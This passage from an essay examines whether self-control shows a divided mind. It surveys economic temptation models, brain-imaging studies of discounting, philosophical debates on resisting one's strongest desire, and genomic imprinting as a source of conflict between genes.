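We can tell these two people apart by offering them a way to restrict themselves. In another version of the model, the person decides in a bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. There is nothing to buy in the bank, so the short-run self does not care how much she withdraws, and the long-run self can limit the cash without any effort of self-control. The patient person with a self-control problem would use the bank to raise her saving to 90 per cent, while the less patient person would gain nothing from the restriction. The model also predicts that someone who unexpectedly wins a small amount of cash in the nightclub will spend all of it, but will save most of a similar gain in her bank account.

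A desire for restrictions is good evidence of a self-control problem, then, but we would expect a rival to behave differently in the bank from the short-run self. A part of Sally that wanted to spend tomorrow, and could plan for it, would try to withdraw more money today.

Because the short-run self is completely short-sighted, the model's predictions also depend on how long a period is. Whether a pie that arrives in an hour tempts Sally depends on whether the economist counts an hour or a whole evening as one period. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that the standard model is too sensitive to this choice, and that letting the short-run self look a little way ahead solves the problem. This change makes the model more realistic and the short-run self slightly more like an agent.

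### Temptation without a second self

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models a single chooser throughout. In its example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would like to eat a vegetarian dish, but she knows she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime if there is one on the menu. She may therefore prefer a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both. A standard chooser would never prefer the shorter menu, because she could ignore the hamburger.

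Their formula gives every option two scores. The commitment score, *u*, measures how good the option would be if it were the only one, and the temptation score, *v*, measures how strongly it attracts her at lunchtime. She chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The value of a menu is this highest total minus the highest *v* on the menu.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 8 and *v* = 1, and the hamburger has *u* = 3 and *v* = 4. If both are on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian dish because its scores total 9 and the hamburger's total 7, and the menu is worth 9 − 4 = 5. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 9 − 1 = 8. She eats the same lunch in both restaurants, but the longer menu is worth 3 less because she has to resist the hamburger. If the hamburger's temptation score rose to 8, she would eat it, and the longer menu would be worth only 3, the same as a menu with only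 the hamburger.

Her preferences stay the same from morning to lunchtime, and in the morning she already takes account of how the craving will feel. In a later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer say that when there are finitely many options and periods, their model covers all the behaviour that models with changing preferences can produce. Unlike those models, it also covers people who resist temptation.

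The two approaches differ over who benefits when a temptation disappears. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz described a person as a series of selves with different preferences. In his model, taking the hamburger off the menu helps the morning self and harms the lunchtime self, so we cannot say that the person is better off. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has only one self, and she is better off without the hamburger. The number of agents in a model can therefore affect whether we judge the person to be better off, even when it doesn't change what anyone orders.

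Even though Gul and Pesendorfer's model has only one chooser, it can have Sally tempted by something she would get no pleasure from, because the temptation score need not have any connection with what she values. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self cares about the pleasure of every short-run self, so whatever tempts Sally must be something she would enjoy.

### More complicated choices

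If a single chooser could explain only simple cases, more complicated ones might be evidence for two choosers. Fudenberg and Levine thought an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) showed something important about the cost of self-control. Participants memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then walked to a table to choose chocolate cake or fruit salad. When the real desserts were on the table, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering two. When there were only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

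Fudenberg and Levine identify the long-run self with the part of the mind that also has to remember the number. They argue that if remembering makes self-control harder, using a lot of self-control should also make further self-control harder. The difficulty should therefore rise more and more steeply as temptation grows.

Such a cost can make a person's choice depend on an option he rejects. Suppose a man values broccoli at 30, frozen yogurt at 20 and ice cream at 10 when he takes everything into account, but their immediate pleasures are 0, 4 and 6. The cost of self-control is half the square of the pleasure he gives up by not choosing the most pleasurable option available. With only broccoli and yogurt on offer, broccoli has a cost of 8 and a net value of 22, so he chooses it over yogurt, at 20. When ice cream is added, the cost rises to 18 for broccoli and 2 for yogurt. Their net values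 are then 12 and 18, and ice cream's is 10, so he chooses yogurt.

This pattern could easily look like a compromise between two agents, but a single chooser would also produce it if the effort of self-control rose increasingly steeply. Gul and Pesendorfer's original model cannot produce the pattern because the effort rises in a straight line. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) extends the model to allow a steeper rise without adding another self.

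Gul and Pesendorfer also assumed that a combination of two menus is never better than the better menu or worse than the worse one. In *Temptation–Driven Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Someone might, for example, crave chocolate on half of all days and crisps on the other half. If broccoli is worth 10 to him and resisting a craving subtracts 4, a menu of broccoli and chocolate is worth 8 on average, and so is a menu of broccoli and crisps. A menu with all three tempts him every day, so it is worth only 6, less than either smaller menu. Two cravings within a single agent are enough to produce this result.

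### How much a theory of many selves can explain

The opposite danger is that a theory with enough selves can explain anything. Suppose one part of a woman gives a beach holiday 3 points and everything else 0. A second part gives the beach 0, the mountains 2 and a business conference −5. Each part's scores count more when it has more at stake, so we multiply them by the gap between its best and worst available options. If only the beach and the mountains are available, the beach gets 3 × 3 = 9 and the mountains get 2 × 2 = 4, so she goes to the beach. If the conference is also available, the second part's gap rises to 7. The mountains then get 2 × 7 = 14 and the beach still gets 9, so she goes to the mountains.

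These two selves explain why an unwanted conference would change her choice. But if she made another odd choice, a researcher could explain it by adding a third self, and could keep adding selves for further odd choices. Ambrus and Rozen's (2015) *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* shows that such a theory typically has no testable implications unless it limits the number of selves. This is true even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine to produce a decision.

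Thaler and Shefrin's model avoids this problem because it does not add a new kind of self for each new observation, and Fudenberg and Levine's model makes quite precise predictions. But a model of one chooser with a cost of self-control makes the same predictions, so the choices they describe cannot show whether there are two kinds of self or one. Allowing an unlimited number of selves would make a theory fit too many patterns of choice. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are, and at least part of this must come from something other than the choices the theory is meant to explain.

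Evidence for a rival agent might come from how the tempted part reacts before the temptation arrives. The effort of self-control affects Sally when she tries to refuse the pie, but it does not involve planning ahead. If reasons for choosing another restaurant came to her only when she was about to book one without desserts, and changed whenever she answered them, a rival agent would be a better explanation. Researchers would first have to rule out that she had mixed feelings about the diet.

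Another source of evidence is how people behave when one system stops working. If disabling one part of the brain left a person who pursued only immediate pleasures, and disabling another left one who pursued only distant benefits, the two aims would seem to have separate mechanisms. A person who became more impulsive after a single injury would be much weaker evidence, because one system might make all their choices and the injury might have damaged their ability to imagine the future.

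Researchers could also look for two valuations of the same reward in the brain at the same moment. If one fell sharply with any delay and the other hardly fell at all, this would be hard to explain as a single valuation with an added cost. Fudenberg and Levine cited an imaging experiment that seemed to have found something like this.

### Immediate and delayed rewards in the brain

Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen published this experiment in 2004. They scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The rewards were gift certificates worth $5 to $40, with delays of up to six weeks. In some choices the earlier reward was available the same day, and in others both rewards came later.

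The team was testing a simplified version of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward available now counts in full. Every later reward loses a fixed share of its value for not being immediate, then a little more for each week of delay. If the fixed loss is 30 per cent and each week takes off another 1 per cent, $25 in two weeks is worth about $17, so a person would rather have $20 today. If both rewards come four weeks later, the $25 is worth about $16.50 and the $20 about $13.40, so she prefers the $25.

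Two systems could produce the same choices as a single chooser who follows the formula. A patient system values $20 today at 20 and $25 in two weeks at 24.5. An impatient system responds only to immediate rewards, so it adds 8.6 to the $20 and nothing to the $25. The $20 is chosen because its total is 28.6, compared with 24.5 for the $25. When neither reward is immediate, the impatient system adds nothing, so the patient system chooses the $25. Choices therefore cannot show whether there are two systems or a single chooser, but brain activity might.

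McClure and colleagues found more activity in several regions associated with emotion and reward when one of the rewards was immediate. Foxall lists these regions as the ventral striatum, the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which are involved in planning and calculation, were active in all the choices. When one reward was immediate, these parts were relatively more active if the person chose to wait. In 2007 the team reported a similar result for thirsty people who chose between small drinks of juice or water now and larger ones a few minutes later.

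Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) tested whether the regions associated with reward belonged to an impatient system. They scanned about a dozen people who chose between $20 immediately and a larger amount after a delay of up to six months. They used each person's choices to estimate how quickly money lost value for that person as the delay grew. If the regions belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster than this value. Instead, activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex fell at about the same rate as the value, so it fell more slowly in patient people than in impatient ones.

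This suggests another explanation of the earlier experiment. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically and *k* is 0.05 per day. To her, $20 today is worth $20, and $25 in two weeks is worth about $14.70. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, they are worth $8 and about $7.80. A brain region that tracked the value of whatever was on offer would be much more active for the first pair, even if it also responded to delayed rewards. McClure and colleagues' result might therefore reflect either a single value signal or a separate system for immediate rewards.

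Kable and Glimcher's experiment is better evidence about these regions because it measured how their activity changed with each person's own valuation. The result counts strongly against the claim that the regions respond only to immediate rewards, but it does not show that a single system in the brain makes the choices. The value signal could result from earlier competition between systems, just as the price of a house reflects what both the buyer and the seller wanted. Both studies also had very small samples by present standards.

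McClure and colleagues' other finding, about the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, can also be interpreted in more than one way. These regions are active in many difficult tasks that involve no delayed reward. They might represent a patient system's preference for waiting, but they might also help a single chooser compare sums of money or keep to an intention. The stimulation studies that Ainslie cites support the idea that these regions help people keep to an intention.

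In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel reminded people of events they had planned, such as a holiday, while offering them money that would arrive around the time of those events. The reminders made people more willing to wait for the money. A doer that cared only about the present should not respond to imagining the future more clearly. The result suggests that some impatience comes from failing to picture a later reward, which is more like missing information than having a different aim.

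Researchers still use the idea of two competing systems, especially to explain addiction. In the model Foxall describes, people discount the future steeply when an impulsive system is overactive and an executive system is underactive. But he also says the two systems complement each other in producing behaviour, and he adds a higher level at which a person examines the systems' competing demands. His account therefore allows for one person who weighs two kinds of influence. Ainslie objects to the simplified discounting formula itself, because he thinks it cannot easily explain how people resist temptation while giving it their full attention.

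The newest evidence has not settled the dispute. Hayden and Niv's doubts about value signals also apply to Kable and Glimcher's results. Chericoni and colleagues' 2026 recordings do not test the question directly, because their players earned points within seconds and never chose between a reward now and one next month. A simple division into one brain system for immediate rewards and another for delayed ones now looks unlikely. A more complicated division is still possible, but finding regions that become active at different times would not be enough to show that there are two agents.

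## Resisting one's strongest desire

Another argument for a divided mind starts from everyday willpower instead of brain scans. People sometimes seem to resist what they most want at the very moment they want it. If a single motivational system always acts on its strongest desire, this kind of resistance might require a second system. The puzzle consists of three claims, each of which seems plausible when the dessert cart stops beside Sally:

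1. If Sally most wants to do something and believes she is free to do it, she will at least try to do it, if she does anything intentionally.
2. While the cart is beside her, Sally most wants to eat the pie and believes she is free to eat it.
3. During that time, she intentionally refuses the pie.

These claims cannot all be true. We could keep the principle that people do what they most want to do, which Sripada calls the "Law of Desire", by denying that Sally most wants the pie. But then she would refuse it without needing willpower. Booking a restaurant without desserts, as in Ainslie's account, raises no puzzle, because she does it while she still prefers the diet. The puzzle is about synchronic self-control, in which a person resists a desire while having it.

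The strongest desire here is the one with the most power to produce action, which may not be the one that feels most intense. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, gives the example of a psychiatrist who feels an intense urge to have sex with a patient. Her desire not to do so may be stronger even though it involves little feeling. Many victories over intense cravings are therefore not puzzling. But we shouldn't define the strongest desire as whichever one the person acts on, because resisting it would then be impossible by definition. Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, points out that preferences are supposed to explain what people do, not just summarise it.

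### Helpful thoughts and self-commands

Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith tried to solve the puzzle without dividing the mind. They took their example from a children's story in which Frog and Toad cannot stop eating cookies. Both care more about their health than about immediate pleasure, but the sight and smell of the cookies make eating another one their strongest desire. Then they find themselves picturing the cookies as lumps of fat in their stomachs, and they stop wanting more.

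Kennett and Smith answer that this picture simply occurred to Frog, because he is disposed to have such thoughts when he most wants to eat. If he had called it up deliberately, we would have to ask why he did so when his strongest desire was to eat. The Law of Desire covers only what people do intentionally, so it does not rule out a thought that simply occurs to him.

An obvious objection to Kennett and Smith's view is that willpower feels like something people do. Sripada imagines Frog telling himself to squash his desire with all his might, which would be odd if he could only wait for a helpful thought. A helpful thought can also occur by luck. If Sally happened to remember her overdue taxes and lost her appetite, she would not have controlled herself. Kennett and Smith can reply that Frog's thought comes from a reliable disposition and Sally's does not. But Mele reports that Kennett later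 accepted that some synchronic self-control is intentional.

Mele's own solution relies on people's ability to do several things at once. Ian is watching golf on television when he thinks he should be painting the shed. He most wants to watch golf, but he can also say to himself, "Get off your butt, Ian, and paint that shed!" Giving himself this command is an alternative to keeping quiet, not to watching golf.

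Suppose Ian's desire to watch has a strength of 10 and his desire to paint has a strength of 7. His desire to give the command has a strength of 3, and his desire to keep quiet has a strength of 2. He will keep watching and give the command. If he usually obeys his own commands, or if this one makes him think of how pleased his wife will be, his desire to paint may rise to 11 and he will get up.

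Mele argues that a desire does not always pass its full strength on to desires for what would help satisfy it. Ian can therefore want to watch the golf without wanting just as strongly to keep quiet, even though the command threatens his viewing. He is thinking about the golf and perhaps about his wife's surprise, but hardly at all about the advantages of keeping quiet. Sripada finds this explanation backwards because it makes self-control depend on the same narrow attention that causes temptation, whereas we usually think of willpower as coming from a wider view of what matters.

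Sripada also objects that telling oneself to stop can help only someone who has already started to give in. Mele denies this. A man with a cookie in his hand may most want to eat it and still have time to tell himself to stop before he takes a bite. Mele compares him to a driver who is about to turn left, sees a dog run into the road and doesn't turn. Their main disagreement is about whether successful self-control changes which desire is strongest. Mele thinks it does, while Sripada thinks a person can hold out for several minutes against a desire that remains the strongest throughout.

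### A power that only one system has

Sripada's main example is Mike, who has been afraid of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. During dinner at his boss's house, a large Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. Mike's strongest desire is to run out of the room, but he judges that this would make a scene and harm his career. He stays on the sofa by an effort of will until his boss takes the dog away a few minutes later. According to Sripada, running remained Mike's strongest desire throughout, but he never began to do it.

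Sripada explains this with his division between a deliberative system and an emotional one. He proposes that only the deliberative system can use willpower, and that only desires in that system count for or against doing so. Mike's fear gives him a strong desire to run, but that desire does not affect whether he tries to suppress it.

Suppose Mike's desire to run has a strength of 10 and his desire to stay has a strength of 6. If the stronger desire always won, he would run. But his deliberative system compares only his desire to stay, at 6, with his reluctance to make the effort of suppressing his fear, at 2, so he begins to suppress it. If he can hold back 5 units of the fear's force, only 5 will affect his action, which is less than 6, so he will stay. If the dog were more frightening and his desire to run were 12, the same effort would leave 7 units, and he would run.

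Emotions can still indirectly influence the decision to use willpower. A man who knows from experience that he will eat a pie even if he tries to resist it may decide not to try. Sripada says the man decides this because he wants to avoid pointless effort, a desire that belongs to the deliberative system. Fear can also act before a person can make this decision, as when someone sees a dog in the street and runs without having time to think.

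The example works only if suppression blocks the effect of Mike's desire and leaves its strength at 10. If suppression weakened the desire to 5, staying would become what he most wanted, as Mele says. Sripada allows for both. He compares blocking to wrapping a porcelain vase in packaging, which stops it from breaking without making it less fragile.

### Two objections to the divided mind

A defender of the Law of Desire can object that dividing the mind leaves the puzzle unsolved, because the two systems produce competing desires and the stronger one should still prevail. Sripada replies that something besides the two desires can determine what the person does. The philosopher Randolph Clarke had compared competing desires to two air jets blowing on a ping-pong ball from opposite sides. The ball normally moves away from the stronger jet, but it can roll towards that jet if the table slopes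 steeply enough.

The defender might then say that the power to suppress a desire is part of the strength of the desire that started the suppression, which would make Mike's desire to stay the stronger one after all. Sripada rejects this on the general principle that when someone's action starts a process, the power of that process does not belong to the desire behind the action. If a man presses a button to make a forklift raise a heavy load, the power to lift it belongs to the forklift, not to his desire for the load to rise.

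He supports the principle with another example. Sally wants pie but also wants to stay on her diet, and on Monday she suppresses her desire for pie. On Tuesday, both desires are as strong as before and she makes the same attempt, but someone has given her a pill that weakens the brain circuits she uses for suppression. She eats the pie. If the power to suppress were part of her desire to stay on the diet, that desire would have to be weaker on Tuesday, but the pill weakened only the circuits.

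That is a good reason to distinguish the strength of a desire from the power of a process it starts. It isn't a reason to divide the mind, since a single system could also have a mechanism for suppression. Sripada needs the division to explain why Mike starts to suppress his fear when he most wants to run. He answers that fear doesn't affect whether Mike starts, but Mele doubts this. Seeing a no-smoking sign can weaken a smoker's desire to light up, because he doesn't want to offend anyone. If desires can weaken one another like this, a craving might also weaken the desire to use willpower. Mele grants that Sripada could accept this, since a weakened desire might still be strong enough to start the suppression. If fear reduced the strength of Mike's desire to stay from 6 to 4, that desire would still outweigh his reluctance to make an effort.

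The other objection is that only whole people perform actions. If only Mike's deliberative system holds him on the sofa, it may seem that Mike himself does not. Sripada replies that nobody considers everything they care about before acting, so nearly every action comes from only some of a person's motives. He gives the example of a selfish man who forgets his wife's birthday. Only part of the man's memory failed, but we blame him because the failure reflects what he does and does not care about. Willpower similarly belongs to Mike because it reflects something he values.

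This reply is convincing, but it applies to both systems. Eating the pie could also reflect something Sally values, such as pleasure or good company. If so, giving in would be as much her own action as refusing, and we could not identify Sally with her deliberative system and treat her emotional system as foreign to her.

### What the evidence shows about willpower

Sripada supports his account with brain-imaging studies of people regulating their emotions. In a typical study, participants practise ways of weakening their reactions to frightening or disgusting pictures, such as reinterpreting the scene or viewing it like a detached observer. They then see new pictures in a scanner, each preceded by a cue either to regulate their reaction or simply to look. Several dozen such studies had found that regulation involves a network mainly in the prefrontal cortex. Greater activity in this network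 was associated with milder negative feelings, weaker bodily signs of arousal and less activity in brain regions involved in emotion.

These studies are good evidence that people can regulate their emotions on purpose, since the participants did so when they received the signal. But the participants presumably most wanted to follow the instructions. Kennett and Smith deny only that people can regulate their emotions intentionally when they most want to do something else, so the studies do not refute them. The studies also do not show that Mele is wrong about what happens to the strength of a desire.

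Sripada's other evidence comes from exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. He describes Paul, who is so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because it required taking a glass lift. In weekly sessions, Paul faces heights that keep his distress at about 70 to 80 on a scale of 0 to 100. His therapist tells him to stop himself from withdrawing, but not to regulate the fear itself. After a dozen sessions, he climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building in a safety harness. Sripada thinks it plausible that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to get away from the height.

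Mele replies that a man who once refused to enter a glass lift and now climbs down a fire escape has changed a great deal. When he climbs, his desire to continue may be slightly stronger than his desire to stop, perhaps by 51 to 49. Paul's distress ratings cannot show whether these figures should be reversed, because they measure how he feels, not how strongly he is motivated. Patients in this kind of therapy also learn that a racing heart does not mean they are in danger.

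People's reports of how strong their desires are are not much better evidence. Mele cites a 2012 study in which Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked people to rate their everyday desires. People who tried to resist desires they had rated "irresistible" succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and those who did not try acted on only 71 per cent of such desires. Mele does not rule out that a weaker desire could override a stronger one, but he thinks nobody has yet shown this.

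Sripada also argues that people use willpower to support their judgement about what to do, never to oppose it. It would be bizarre if a man who most wants to keep to his diet used willpower to give in to a weaker craving for cake. This asymmetry makes sense if only the deliberative system can use willpower.

Mele gives the counterexample of a boy called Bruce, who has decided to break into a neighbour's house with some other Cub Scouts although he judges it best not to. Bruce is frightened, but he masters his fear and picks the lock. He seems to have used willpower against his own judgement. Mele suggests that any commitment, whether a judgement or a decision, might be able to start the process of suppression. If he is right, willpower is a tool the whole person can use for good or bad ends, and does not belong to one side of a conflict.

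### Several systems and one winner

Haas argues in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* that Sripada was right to reject a single system but did not follow the idea through. On Haas's view, people have a hardwired system, a habit system and a deliberative system. As in Daw and colleagues' model, the system whose estimate is likely to be most accurate takes control. The others then stop evaluating.

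Suppose Sally's habit system values the pie at 7 and her deliberative system values fruit at 9. She has faced this choice many times, so the habit system's estimate is more accurate and that system takes control. Sally eats the pie. Haas argues that she has not acted against her strongest desire, even though 9 is more than 7, because the losing system's valuation is no longer active. If the deliberative system had taken control, she would have chosen fruit. Either way, she does what the system in control values most.

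Haas concludes that people cannot resist their strongest desire, though they can resist very strong ones. Most everyday self-control is still possible on this view. For example, Sally can refuse the pie at the table despite an intense craving, as long as the system in control favours refusing.

The argument depends on its rule for arbitration, which is to choose the most accurate system. That rule makes sense for habit and planning, because both estimate the same reward. It makes less sense for systems with different aims, just as we could not settle a dispute between a buyer and a seller by asking which of them had valued the house more accurately. If Mike's fear and his deliberation both estimate what is best for Mike, Haas's rule may apply, but then they are not opposed agents. If they have different aims, we need another rule.

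Haas also objects that Sripada gives no rule at all for settling disagreements between the two systems, so that Sally might decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it. This is a little unfair, because Sripada suggests that the slower system can override the faster one, and that the result depends on the strength of the desire and the power of suppression. That procedure would settle the disagreement, even though the losing desire stays active.

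### Changing what gets attention

Watzl thinks people can resist what they most want without a divided mind or any special power of will. If Sally prefers the pie, its smell and appearance attract her attention, which helps turn her preference into reaching for it. But she may also prefer not to pay attention to the pie. If she acts on this second preference by turning to a friend and asking about his holiday, she intentionally breaks the link between wanting the pie and taking it. Both preferences can belong to the same motivational system.

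Watzl argues that someone can want the pie most without wanting to think about it, because people need not want everything that happens on the way to getting what they want. Someone picking up a coin has to move her fingers in a particular way, but she may not have wanted to move them that way. A shopper may also want a cookie more than laundry detergent and still prefer to look for the detergent first. Her attention keeps going to the cookies although she would rather direct it elsewhere.

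Watzl illustrates this with Walter Mischel's experiments with children. Each child could eat one treat immediately or wait and get two. Children who reminded themselves that they would get two cookies later waited less time than usual, presumably because this kept them thinking about cookies. Children waited longer if they sang songs in their heads, thought about something fun, or concentrated on a cookie's shape, for example by imagining it as a UFO with raisins for aliens.

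This account can explain Mike's behaviour quite well. He could concentrate on what his boss was saying and so never begin to run. The dog would keep distracting him, and he would have to keep turning his attention back to his boss, which may be partly why staying felt so hard. But someone frightened of a dog often wants to keep an eye on it. If Mike's desire to watch the dog were stronger than his desire to look away, he would fail to keep his attention on his boss. Watzl accepts that such attempts often fail, and his account does not guarantee that Mike could hold out for as long as he liked.

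Sripada's later work is closer to this than his original account. In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada (2020) argues that self-control consists of small mental actions, such as redirecting attention, stopping a movement or keeping a memory out of mind. Each action blocks a "response pulse", a tendency, usually lasting less than a second, to respond in a certain way. In one laboratory task, people must look away from a moving cross. Even after hundreds of attempts, they still feel a pull to look towards it and must override it each time. A craving or a fear produces a long stream of such pulses, and self-control is the skill of blocking them one after another.

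On this later account, too, control works in only one direction. The mechanisms that block response pulses have no higher mechanism to block their own responses. But the pull towards the cross does not adapt when the person keeps resisting it. A craving that worked only through such pulses would be more like a series of reflexes than a rival agent.

### Whether the two systems are agents

Sripada's two systems seem at first to meet both of Spurrett's conditions for agents in conflict. The emotional system produces a desire for Mike to run, the deliberative system produces a desire for him to stay, and he cannot do both. Each system can also influence what he does. The deliberative system can suppress his fear, while the emotional system can fill his mind with thoughts of the dog, make staying unpleasant, or make him run before he has time to think.

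The two systems could be in conflict even though only the deliberative system can suppress the other. A father who locks the biscuit cupboard is in conflict with his small daughter over the biscuits, although all she can do is scream. But the power to suppress isn't enough for conflict. A car's brakes work against its engine, but they aren't in conflict because neither has preferences. Sripada's account of willpower therefore gives the deliberative system a way to act on its preferences if it has any, but doesn't settle whether either system has preferences of its own.

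Mike's fear could persist even if the two systems had the same aim but different information. The system that produces the fear may be unable to use his knowledge that the dog is friendly, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion persists in people who know the lines are equal in length.

Sripada's own explanation of why we have two systems also suggests that they share an aim and divide the work. An animal sometimes has to act before it has time to think, so it needs a fast system for emergencies and a slow one for everything else. The slow system should be able to override the fast one because the slow system takes more of the animal's long-term interests into account. The fast system is useful to Mike for the same reason as the slow one, even though it makes a mistake about this particular dog.

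The emotional system would be a separate agent only if it looked for another way to get Mike away from the dog once he had stopped himself from running. If it suddenly occurred to him that he ought to make a phone call in the next room, that would look like a new tactic, but fear might have supplied only the goal, as a craving might for a smoker who works out how to get cigarettes. The deliberative system is a much better candidate, since it weighs evidence, makes plans and looks for other means when one fails. But those abilities are what make Mike himself an agent. If only the deliberative system has them, his struggle on the sofa is between one agent and a fear he cannot switch off.

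## Genes with opposed interests in one brain

Mike's fear and his judgement both serve Mike's interests, so it is hard to treat them as opponents. But some of his genes would leave more copies if he behaved in one way, while others would leave more if he behaved in another. If each group of genes could produce a system in his brain that promoted the behaviour favouring that group, his brain would contain agents with opposed aims.

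### Bob and Maddy

Spurrett retells an example that Haig published in 2003. Bob has a half-sister, Maddy, who has the same mother but a different father. Bob can do something that raises Maddy's expected number of offspring by B and lowers his own by C. Any gene that Bob inherited from his mother has a one in two chance of also being in Maddy, so helping her increases the expected number of copies of that gene if B is more than 2C. Maddy did not inherit any genes from Bob's father, so helping her reduces the expected number of copies of Bob's paternal genes, however large B is.

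Suppose C is 1 and B is 3. Helping is then worth 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5 for a gene from Bob's mother and 0 − 1 = −1 for a gene from his father. Natural selection would favour a maternal gene that made Bob help and a paternal gene that made him refuse.

Most genes have the same effect whichever parent they came from. The average probability that Maddy carries such a gene is one in four, so selection favours helping only if B is more than 4C. With the same figures, helping is worth 3 × ¼ − 1 = −0.25, halfway between the other two results. If B were 5, helping would be worth 0.25, and selection would disfavour helping only for genes that acted as paternal genes.

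Haig used similar arithmetic in a 2005 lecture, according to Azara Blog's *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (2005). He started from a remark credited to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, that he would give his life for more than two brothers or more than eight cousins. Three half-brothers would not be enough, because on average they carry only three-quarters of a copy of each of Haldane's genes. But if they all share his mother, they carry an average of one and a half copies of each gene he inherited from her and no copies of those he inherited from his father.

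Gardner and Ubeda (2017) define conflict between genes by imagining that each gene in turn has full control of a trait. Two genes are in conflict if the version of the trait that would best spread one differs from the version that would best spread the other. They admit that genes do not literally have agendas.

Information can create conflict between Bob's genes, whereas sharing evidence led the two umbrella advisers to agree. The genes' interests differ only when their effects can depend on which parent they came from. Otherwise, the same behaviour would be best for all of them. Sharing the information about origin would not remove the conflict, so the genes are more like players in a game than members of a team. A paternal gene would still gain nothing from Maddy's children.

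Some of what Gardner and Ubeda count as conflict, however, is disagreement of the umbrella kind, which more information would end. Suppose an ornament costs any animal 2 and brings males, but not females, a benefit of 5. A gene that is equally common in both sexes gains 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 on average from producing the ornament. A gene on the X chromosome loses about 0.3 on average, because two-thirds of its copies are in females. But if both genes could respond to the animal's sex, both would gain 3 from producing the ornament in males.

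### How a gene can act on its origin

Opposed interests make no difference unless genes have a way to act on them, and genomic imprinting provides one. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, it adds molecular marks to some genes, and these marks change how active the genes are in its offspring. The marks last for the offspring's life but are reset in its own eggs or sperm. A gene that a man received from his mother therefore carries a father's mark when he passes it to his daughter. In many cases, the mark completely silences one parent's copy.

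The two mouse genes whose effects on growth cancel out, *Igf2* and *Igf2r*, are imprinted in opposite directions. Only the father's copy of *Igf2*, which promotes growth, is active, while only the mother's copy of *Igf2r* is active. Haig's kinship theory of imprinting explains why. A foetus grows at its mother's expense, and what it takes may leave less for her later offspring. Those offspring may have a different father, so harm to them reduces the spread of the foetus's paternal genes less than that of its maternal genes. Mice are smaller than usual when *Igf2* is inactive and larger when both copies are active. In primates, both copies of *Igf2r* are active, so this conflict does not take the same form in people.

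The kinship theory has rivals. According to the coadaptation theory, offspring do better when their traits fit their mother's, so selection can favour using the copy of a gene that they share with her. An imprinted gene that evolved this way would be a sign of cooperation. *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals* calls the kinship theory the most widely accepted and best supported of three hypotheses, and *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases* still lists it as one of several. Spurrett's question requires only that some imprinted genes fit the kinship theory, and *Igf2* fits it very well.

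In *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care*, Úbeda (2008) extended the theory to species in which fathers help raise the young. He found that a change in how much each parent contributes can reverse which copy of a gene should be active, even if the father never contributes more than the mother.

A more important limit is that only some decisions could put a person's genes in conflict. Haig (2011), in *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship*, explains that imprinting should affect behaviour only towards relatives who are more closely related through one parent than through the other. Mothers, fathers and half-siblings are the clearest examples. Imprinting should not affect behaviour towards a person's own children, who are equally related to both halves of her genome, or towards strangers, who are related to neither.

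Sally's choice about the pie mainly affects Sally, so her maternal and paternal genes gain or lose together. An imprinted gene might still influence her appetite as a side effect of what it did when she was a breastfed baby. But the theory gives no reason to expect her genes to conflict over dessert, or another woman's to conflict over two job offers. Many decisions that people agonise over are like these, which greatly limits how much inner conflict the theory could explain.

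### Imprinting in brains and behaviour

A mouse embryo with genes from two fathers and no mother dies, and so does one with genes from two mothers and no father. Researchers can keep cells from such embryos alive by mixing them with normal embryonic cells to make an animal called a chimera. Barry Keverne and colleagues (1996) marked the abnormal cells in chimeras and traced where they ended up in the brain.

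Chimeras with added cells that had only maternal genes grew small bodies and large brains, while those with added cells that had only paternal genes grew large bodies and small brains. The maternal-only cells were common in the cortex, especially at the front, and in the striatum and hippocampus, but they contributed little to the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hunger, sex and body temperature. The paternal-only cells were common in and around the hypothalamus and rare in the cortex.

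The body sizes fit the kinship theory, because paternal genes should favour taking more from the mother. The brains are much harder to interpret, because there was no established explanation of why a large cortex should benefit maternal genes. Spurrett quotes Austin Burt and Trivers, who called the meaning of these facts "mostly obscure", and Haig, who thought they supported only "wild speculations".

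Christopher Gregg and colleagues (2010), including Haig, tried to count the imprinted genes in the mouse brain by crossing two strains of mice and measuring which parent's copy of each gene was active in the offspring. They reported parental effects at more than 1,300 places in the genome, about ten times as many as were known before. Brian DeVeale and colleagues (2012) re-examined this result and concluded that errors in the method and ordinary variation between samples could explain most of the new cases. Later reviews give totals close to those from before the 2010 study. *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* gives over 100 in mice and over 50 in humans, and *The coadaptation theory for genomic imprinting* gives about 100 for mammals.

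The smaller count makes it less likely that imprinting shapes the brain in thousands of small ways, but a few genes can have large effects. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* lists imprinted genes in mice that affect how mothers care for their pups and how the pups behave.

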